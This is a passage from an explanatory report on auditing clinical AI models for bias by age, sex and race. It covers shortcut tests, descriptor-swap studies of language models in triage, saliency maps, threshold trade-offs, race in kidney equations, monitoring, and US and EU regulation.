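2. The developer trains many copies. In some, training rewards the shared layers for encoding age. In others, it penalises them for doing so.
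3. For each copy, the developer measures how accurately a program can read age from the internal numbers, and how large the gap in performance is between older and younger patients.
4. If the gap grows as age becomes easier to read, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

Suppose three copies of a model predict age with average errors of 15, 10 and 5 years, and their sensitivity gaps are 3, 6 and 10 points, respectively. That would point to a shortcut, because the gap grows as the model predicts age more accurately. If the gap were 6 points in all three, something else would be the cause, perhaps the labels. Brown and colleagues tried the method on X-rays and skin images and found some gaps that a shortcut did not explain.

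The method requires retraining, so a hospital can't run it on a product it has bought. Age is also a risk factor for most heart disease, so removing it can discard legitimate information. The copies of the model that encode the least about age may perform worse for everyone.

### Changing one word

Language models allow a simpler experiment because they usually receive a patient's race or sex as text. In a descriptor-swap test, the auditor writes two versions of a case that differ only in the word for race or sex and compares the model's answers, so any consistent difference must come from that word.

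Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, took 120 real emergency department cases from Boston and made five versions of each. Four described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth had no such descriptor. Language models from five families rated the urgency of each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table compares the Black and White versions, with 1,440 comparisons for each model.

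| Model | Level changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Some of these changes are noise, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary even when the text is identical. Noise should cause roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. Across the five models, 462 changes went one way and 112 the other, so the systematic part is about 350 of 7,200 comparisons, or 5%. The comparisons aren't independent, since each model saw the same 120 cases in every run.

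An ordinary subgroup audit would probably have missed this. On the 60 cases with a recorded urgency level, the models were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and the error was almost the same for the Black and White versions. The swap test doesn't show which version got the more accurate rating. These models tended to underestimate urgency, so rating Black patients as more urgent made most of the models slightly more accurate for those patients.

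The paper mainly studies teams of models. Five copies of a model answered separately, read some of one another's answers over two rounds, and then a final step combined their answers into one decision. Wang and colleagues tested each of the five models with four arrangements of which copies saw which answers, and ran every combination three times. The team's decisions were more urgent for the Black versions in 57 of the 60 runs and showed no difference in the other three. The largest average gap for any combination was 0.069 levels, equivalent to moving about 7 patients in 100 by one level.

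Neither removing every demographic word before the final step nor adding an instruction to be fair made a difference. By then the copies had already turned the descriptor into ordinary-looking urgency levels and test orders. Each record looked reasonable on its own, and the gap showed only when the versions were compared. An auditor therefore has to run the swap on the whole system, from the original note to the final decision, rather than only testing each component separately.

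*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a smaller study of another task, tested four open-weight (downloadable) models and found no difference by race or sex that survived correction for multiple comparisons. With only six invented cases, it could easily have missed an effect as small as 5%. It still makes useful proposals for future audits. One is to measure the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the text doesn't. Another is to use several names for each group when a name implies race or sex, because the study's one apparent pattern came from a single name.

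Real notes also convey race through dialect, insurance status and the way doctors describe patients, and changing one word leaves these details in place. A swap test can therefore find no bias even when these details cause it.

An ECG waveform contains no word that an auditor could change to test the effect of sex. Columbia's baseline also takes sex as an input, so an auditor could switch that entry and rerun the model. This would measure the effect of the entry but not of any traces of sex in the waveform. It would also pair a man's recording with a woman's label, a combination that was not in the model's training data.

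### Heat maps and feature rankings

Attribution methods try to show which parts of the input produced a score. For an image or an ECG, the result is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels or stretches of waveform where a small change would alter the score most. For a model that uses named measurements, it is a ranking of the measurements by their contribution to the score.

These methods work well for catching crude errors. If the map for a skin cancer model highlights surgical ink, the error is obvious without a statistical test. The methods can also suggest new ideas. Scientific American reports on an ECG model for sudden cardiac death that relied mostly on features cardiologists already knew. But one feature was new to the medical literature, a subtle slurring in one lead that suggested the electrical signal was breaking up as it crossed the heart muscle. Researchers could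 then look at heart scans of some of the high-risk patients, which is a much better check than the map.

Attribution is far less useful for telling whether a model detects the disease or a coexisting one. A map that highlights the tall waves of a thickened heart is equally consistent with aortic stenosis and with high blood pressure. PheWASNet shows the same limitation with named measurements. Heart rate has the largest weight in its short equations for neutropenia and for respiratory failure, but the weight doesn't show why the heart is beating fast.

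Saliency maps can also misrepresent how the network works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, which mostly traced edges in the image. It takes little effort to repeat that check, or to alter the highlighted stretch of an ECG and see whether the score changes as the map implies. A map that passes both checks is a reasonable source of hypotheses to test by stratification or matching.

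| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-detection | A score that responds to many diseases | Whether the cause is coexisting illness, shared physiology or a shortcut |
| Running the model only on patients with the target | Forms of the disease with low scores | False alarms |
| Negative control | Patterns that the method itself produces | Little, if the control is truly neutral; it may not be |
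| Demographic baseline | Accuracy that age, sex or build could supply | Any proxy the baseline leaves out |
| Baseline from standard ECG measurements | A signal that heart rate or another familiar measurement carries | Which disease changed the measurement |
| Reading race, age or sex from the network's internal numbers | Whether the information is available | Whether the disease score uses it |
| Varying how strongly the network encodes a characteristic | Gaps that grow with the encoding | Gaps with other causes; products that a hospital can't retrain |
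| Descriptor swap | The effect of a stated race or sex on the answer | Race or sex conveyed in other ways; which answer is right |
| Saliency map or feature ranking | Crude errors such as ink or a chest drain | Why a highlighted feature accompanies the disease |

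## What should follow from an audit, and who requires one?

The right response to a performance gap depends on what caused it and who found it. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can change the model, while a hospital that bought it can change only how staff use it.

| Response | Who can do it | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the scores | Either, with local outcomes | The ranking is good but the risks are wrong | Needs enough cases in the group |
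| Change the threshold for a group or setting | The hospital, if the product shows its scores | The ranking is good but too many cases fall below the threshold | More false alarms |
| Restrict the intended use | Either | The ranking is poor in patients whom staff can identify | Those patients go without the tool |
| Add a confirming test | The hospital | There are too many false alarms | Money, delay and some lost cases |
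| Retrain | The developer | Training data were scarce or badly labelled | Time, new testing and perhaps a new regulatory review |
| Withdraw the model | Either | It does more harm than good, and no other response fixes that | Everyone loses the tool |

A confirming test can't find the patients the model missed, and it misses some of those the model correctly flagged. Suppose an ECG model flags 80% of patients with low ejection fraction, and the hospital then requires a blood test for heart strain before it offers a scan. If the blood test is positive in 90% of the flagged patients who have the condition, the two steps find only 72% of cases.

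Liu and colleagues also suggest setting hard-stop thresholds in advance for high-risk situations. A hospital could set one for each patient group, for example by switching off the model for patients over 80 if its sensitivity in that group falls below 60%.

### Recalibrating one group changes who gets an alert

Suppose a model gives some patients in one group a 10% risk of disease, but 20% of them have it. Their actual odds are 0.25, not the predicted 0.11, so the hospital multiplies the predicted odds for everyone in that group by 2.25. If the alert threshold is 20%, a patient in the group whose original score was 10% now triggers an alert. For alerts, the correction has the same effect as lowering that group's threshold from 20% to 10%.

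A hospital that recalibrates by race therefore treats patients differently by race, even if the stated threshold is the same for everyone. The correction's accuracy also depends on the local data. With 25 observed cases in a group, the group's true rate is uncertain by roughly 40% in either direction.

### What one threshold change costs

Suppose an audit finds that a model catches 80% of cases of low ejection fraction overall but only 70% in patients aged 80 and over. The hospital lowers the threshold for the older patients until the model catches 80% of their cases too. The figures below are for 10,000 of these older patients, assuming that 10% have the condition and that the model's scores follow bell curves with an AUROC of about 0.90.

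| Patients aged 80 and over | Old threshold | New threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 700 | 800 | +100 |
| Cases missed | 300 | 200 | −100 |
| False alarms | 900 | 1,500 | +600 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 44% | 35% | −9 points |

The hospital pays for 700 more scans and finds 100 more cases, so there are six false alarms for each extra case found. The last row makes the change look better than it is because it averages the new alerts, of which only 14% are correct, with the old ones.

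Whether six false alarms per extra case caught is too many depends on how much harm a missed case does. A hospital should make the change if it would accept at least six false alarms to catch one more case. Each further increase in sensitivity adds more false alarms per extra case. Going from 80% to 90% would catch another 100 cases but add about 1,200 false alarms, or 12 per case.

### A threshold can't repair a proxy

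Lowering the threshold works only if sick patients below it score higher than most healthy ones. In the earlier example, the model detects only a coexisting disease, C. Of the 8,000 patients without C, 400 have the target condition, and the model gives all 8,000 the same low score. The hospital can keep the threshold above that score and miss all 400, or drop it below and flag all 8,000. The second choice produces 19 false alarms per case found, the same as scanning all 8,000 without the model.

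Real models usually have a weaker form of this fault. The Mayo Clinic model missed most cases of low ejection fraction in patients with a normal ECG, though its scores still gave some indication of which of these patients had it. If those scores follow bell curves, catching 80% of cases would mean flagging more than a third of the patients without the condition. If 1% of patients with a normal ECG had low ejection fraction, each extra case found would bring nearly 60 false alarms.

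When a model relies on a coexisting condition as a proxy for the target disease, the developer should retrain it with more patients who have the target disease alone, then test it on new patients of that kind. If the model still misses them, their disease may leave too little trace on the ECG. The hospital can then restrict the model's use, and should at least tell doctors that a low score doesn't rule out the disease in a patient without the coexisting condition. The developer could also market the model as a general detector of heart disease, used to choose patients for an echocardiogram.

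### Should the threshold depend on the patient's group?

The case for separate thresholds is strongest when a model is badly calibrated in one group. A score of 10% then corresponds to a different risk in that group than in others, so a shared threshold leads to the same decision for patients with different risks. Separate thresholds also worked reliably in Roy and colleagues' simulations.

If the model is well calibrated in every group, separate thresholds are harder to defend. Equalising sensitivity might require a threshold of 10% for women and 15% for men. A woman with a 12% risk would then get a scan and a man with a 14% risk would not, and he could fairly object that he is more likely to be ill.

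Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that a missed case does more harm in some groups than in others, because patients who rarely see a doctor may not get the further chances of a diagnosis that monthly visits provide. That argument concerns access to care, so a threshold based on how often a patient sees a doctor would address it more directly than one based on race.

Using separate thresholds for each group also raises practical problems. Staff need to know each patient's group, but records of race are often missing or wrong. Someone has to decide which threshold applies to a patient with one Black and one White parent. The thresholds for small groups would be based on only a few dozen cases.

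Thresholds for care settings, or for findings such as left bundle branch block, avoid most of these problems. The information is already in the record, and it usually has a clear medical connection to the score. A hospital should probably try these thresholds first, and use race only if a large gap remains and no measured variable explains it.

### Race as an input: the kidney equations

The best-known dispute over race as an input concerns a short equation that estimates how much blood the kidneys filter. Laboratories calculate this estimated glomerular filtration rate from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle. A lower rate means worse kidney function.

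A widely used 2009 equation for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their studies had more creatinine, on average, than others whose kidneys filtered equally well. The multiplication could delay care. In the United States, an adult who isn't on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A non-Black patient with a result of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine would have a result of 20.9 and would not.

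In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function without race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared estimates from different equations with direct measurements of filtration. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A plus sign means that the equation overestimated kidney function.

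| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the race term gave the largest error. Refitting the equation without race spread the error across the groups, but their errors still differed by 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 when the equation included race. Defenders of the old equation can therefore argue that it was more accurate.

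Critics of the old equation reasonably answer that the direction of an error matters as well as its size. The old equation tended to miss kidney disease in Black patients, who have high rates of kidney failure, while the new one tends to detect it early. An estimate of kidney function that is too low also does harm, since doctors may reduce a drug dose or turn down a kidney donor. Critics also object that race is a social category, so one multiplier can't describe the bodies of everyone in it.

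The most useful finding was that better measurement reduces the conflict. Cystatin C is a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Equations that used both substances and left out race were more accurate than the new creatinine equation. They also showed smaller differences between the groups, so race had evidently been a proxy for something that a laboratory could partly measure.

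Where no such test exists, removing race or ethnicity can hurt the people the change was meant to protect, as it did for Asian participants in the UK Biobank diabetes example. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable. Deleting the race field may not remove the influence of race from an ECG network as fully as from an equation, because the network may be able to infer related traits from the waveform.

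### Monitoring takes months for a small group

After responding to a gap, a hospital has to check that the fix works and keeps working. Suppose it runs an ECG model on 2,000 patients a month, 16% of whom have the target condition. One group makes up 3% of the patients and supplies about ten cases a month. The model's sensitivity has been 80% in everyone, and then it drops. The table shows how long the hospital would need to collect cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop with a standard test.

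| Sensitivity falls to | Cases needed | Small group (3%) | Everyone else (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | About 137 | 14 months | 2 weeks |
| 60% | About 36 | Nearly 4 months | 4 days |

Testing every month instead of once would raise the chance of a false alarm, and correcting for that would lengthen the wait. Hospitals that use the same model could pool their cases, but a problem at only one of them would then be harder to see.

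The hospital can track some warning signs every week without knowing patients' diagnoses, including each group's average score, the share of patients flagged and the share of missing inputs. A sudden change suggests a new machine or a software fault, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate.

The table also assumes that the hospital learns about every case, but patients whom the model misses may never have a scan. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and the model flags 80 of them, who are all scanned. Doctors scan only five of the other 20, for reasons unrelated to the model. The hospital then knows of 85 cases, 80 of them flagged, and calculates a sensitivity of 94% instead of the true 80%. To correct this, it could scan a random sample of patients whom the model didn't flag. At the emergency department rates used earlier, 100 such scans would find about four missed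 cases.

### Successful treatment can look like a bad prediction

Alerts from early-warning systems such as CHARTwatch create another problem, because they are meant to change the outcome the system predicts. Suppose a system correctly estimates a 30% risk of death for 100 patients in each of two groups. Staff respond quickly in the first group and prevent 10 of the 30 expected deaths, but they respond slowly in the second and prevent none.

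| | Predicted deaths | Deaths after the alerts | What a calibration check suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30 | 20 | The model overestimates risk |
| Group 2 | 30 | 30 | The model is accurate |

The check flags the wrong group. If the hospital lowers the scores in group 1, some patients will no longer trigger an alert and the deaths may return. Group 2 passes the check even though its patients do not benefit from the system.

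A hospital can avoid this before launch by running the model silently, which means recording its scores without showing them to staff. This gives a clean baseline for each group, but the baseline goes out of date as patients and treatments change. After launch, withholding some alerts at random would give the clearest answer, though few hospitals would accept that for a system they believe saves lives. The next best option is to record, for each group, what staff did after each alert and how quickly they did it. Those records would have revealed the problem in group 2.

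### What the law requires in December 2026

No American rule described here explicitly orders a hospital to carry out a subgroup audit. The non-discrimination rule comes closest.

| Source | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Nobody | Evidence for device applications, including results by group | Recommendation |
| US certification rule for health records | Makers of certified record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply | Binding until December 28, 2026 |
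| US non-discrimination rule | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funds | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Representative data and checks for bias | Binding on AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028 |

#### The FDA

A company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell a higher-risk diagnostic device in the United States, and the agency can ask for more evidence before it agrees. The FDA's published advice on what to submit is not law. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

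The main document is FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that developers evaluate performance in relevant patient groups and includes an example of a model card, a short public summary of how a model works and how well it performs. An FDA agenda for fiscal year 2026 put the final version on its B-list, meaning the agency will publish it if resources allow. An older guidance document, which Liu and colleagues quote, says a device's labelling should include any differences related to gender, race or ethnicity.

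An audit may lead a developer to retrain its model. The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a developer describe future changes in its original application, along with how it will test them. The developer can then make those changes without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A developer who expects to add data from an under-represented group could include that in the plan. Retraining outside the plan may require another application, which gives companies a reason to put it off.

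#### Information about models in hospital records

Many prediction tools come inside a hospital's record software and never go through the FDA's device review. A separate federal rule has covered them since January 1, 2025 (ONC timeline, 2023). ONC, the health department's office for health information technology, certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

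Under the rule, developers of certified software must give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several that an auditor would want, including the intended use, the uses to avoid, the training and test data, and whether the tool uses demographic data. Developers must also manage the tools' risks. In a letter about the plan to abolish these disclosures, the California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

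ONC published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, on October 28. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the source attributes for predictive tools, the risk-management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the duties remain in force until then.

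Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards, the paperwork discouraged investment, and the office considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software. They have the better argument, since clinicians aren't expected to audit models and a committee can't easily plan an audit without knowing who was in the training data.

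#### The non-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all American hospitals. The health department's 2024 rule under that section, available from GovInfo, covers "patient care decision support tools" in § 92.210. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*, this provision forbids covered organisations to use such tools to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

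Since May 1, 2025, the provision has also required hospitals to make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Hospitals may still use a tool that includes race. What counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on the hospital's size and resources. The rule does not specify which measure to use, what sample size is needed or how large a gap is acceptable.

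The duty to identify tools may cover only those that openly use traits such as age or sex. Columbia's baseline ECG model takes both as inputs, so a hospital using it would have to consider the risk. A network that reads only the waveform may fall outside this duty, even if it can infer age and sex, though the general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

A federal court has struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concern gender identity. The list of cancelled provisions that the Federal Register (2026) published in June doesn't include § 92.210. PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule* notes that the remaining provisions are still in force.

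#### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules are more specific about data, but the main ones don't apply yet. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. They will also have to look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Article 13 will require the system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups. Hospitals will have to monitor the systems they use, among other duties.

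The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates apply to the Act's sections on high-risk systems. AI in medical devices has until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, according to a table from the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament lists December 2, 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which under the Act include those that triage emergency patients.

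European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which can make it hard to check for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are in force and widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change allows developers to check for bias but does not require them to.

### What device makers disclose

With so few binding duties, little information about cleared devices is public. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public records of 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, only 28.7% had data by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

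Companies disclose results by race even less often. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* that the public summaries for 3.6% of 692 devices gave the race or ethnicity of the patients studied. The share that gave results by race can't be higher, since those results would also show which groups were studied. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain, but a hospital choosing a product has only the summaries and whatever the company agrees to send.

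Research papers have a similar problem. Siguachi and Williams (2026) reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI from March 2020 to December 2021, before the current reporting checklist existed. Of these, 84% didn't report patients' race or ethnicity, and only 9% mentioned plans for updating the model. Nearly all of the models were still in research, so the figures describe the literature, not products on sale.

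Hospitals can ask for the missing information when they buy a model. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 source attributes into the contract and requiring them again with every update. Runquist supplies sample clauses, with a tiered approach for smaller hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. For an ECG model, the contract should also require sensitivity and specificity at the alert threshold for each group, with the number of cases behind each figure. It should require the same results for patients who have the target disease and no other heart condition. A small hospital may have little power to insist on these terms with a large software company, but hospitals buying together would have more.
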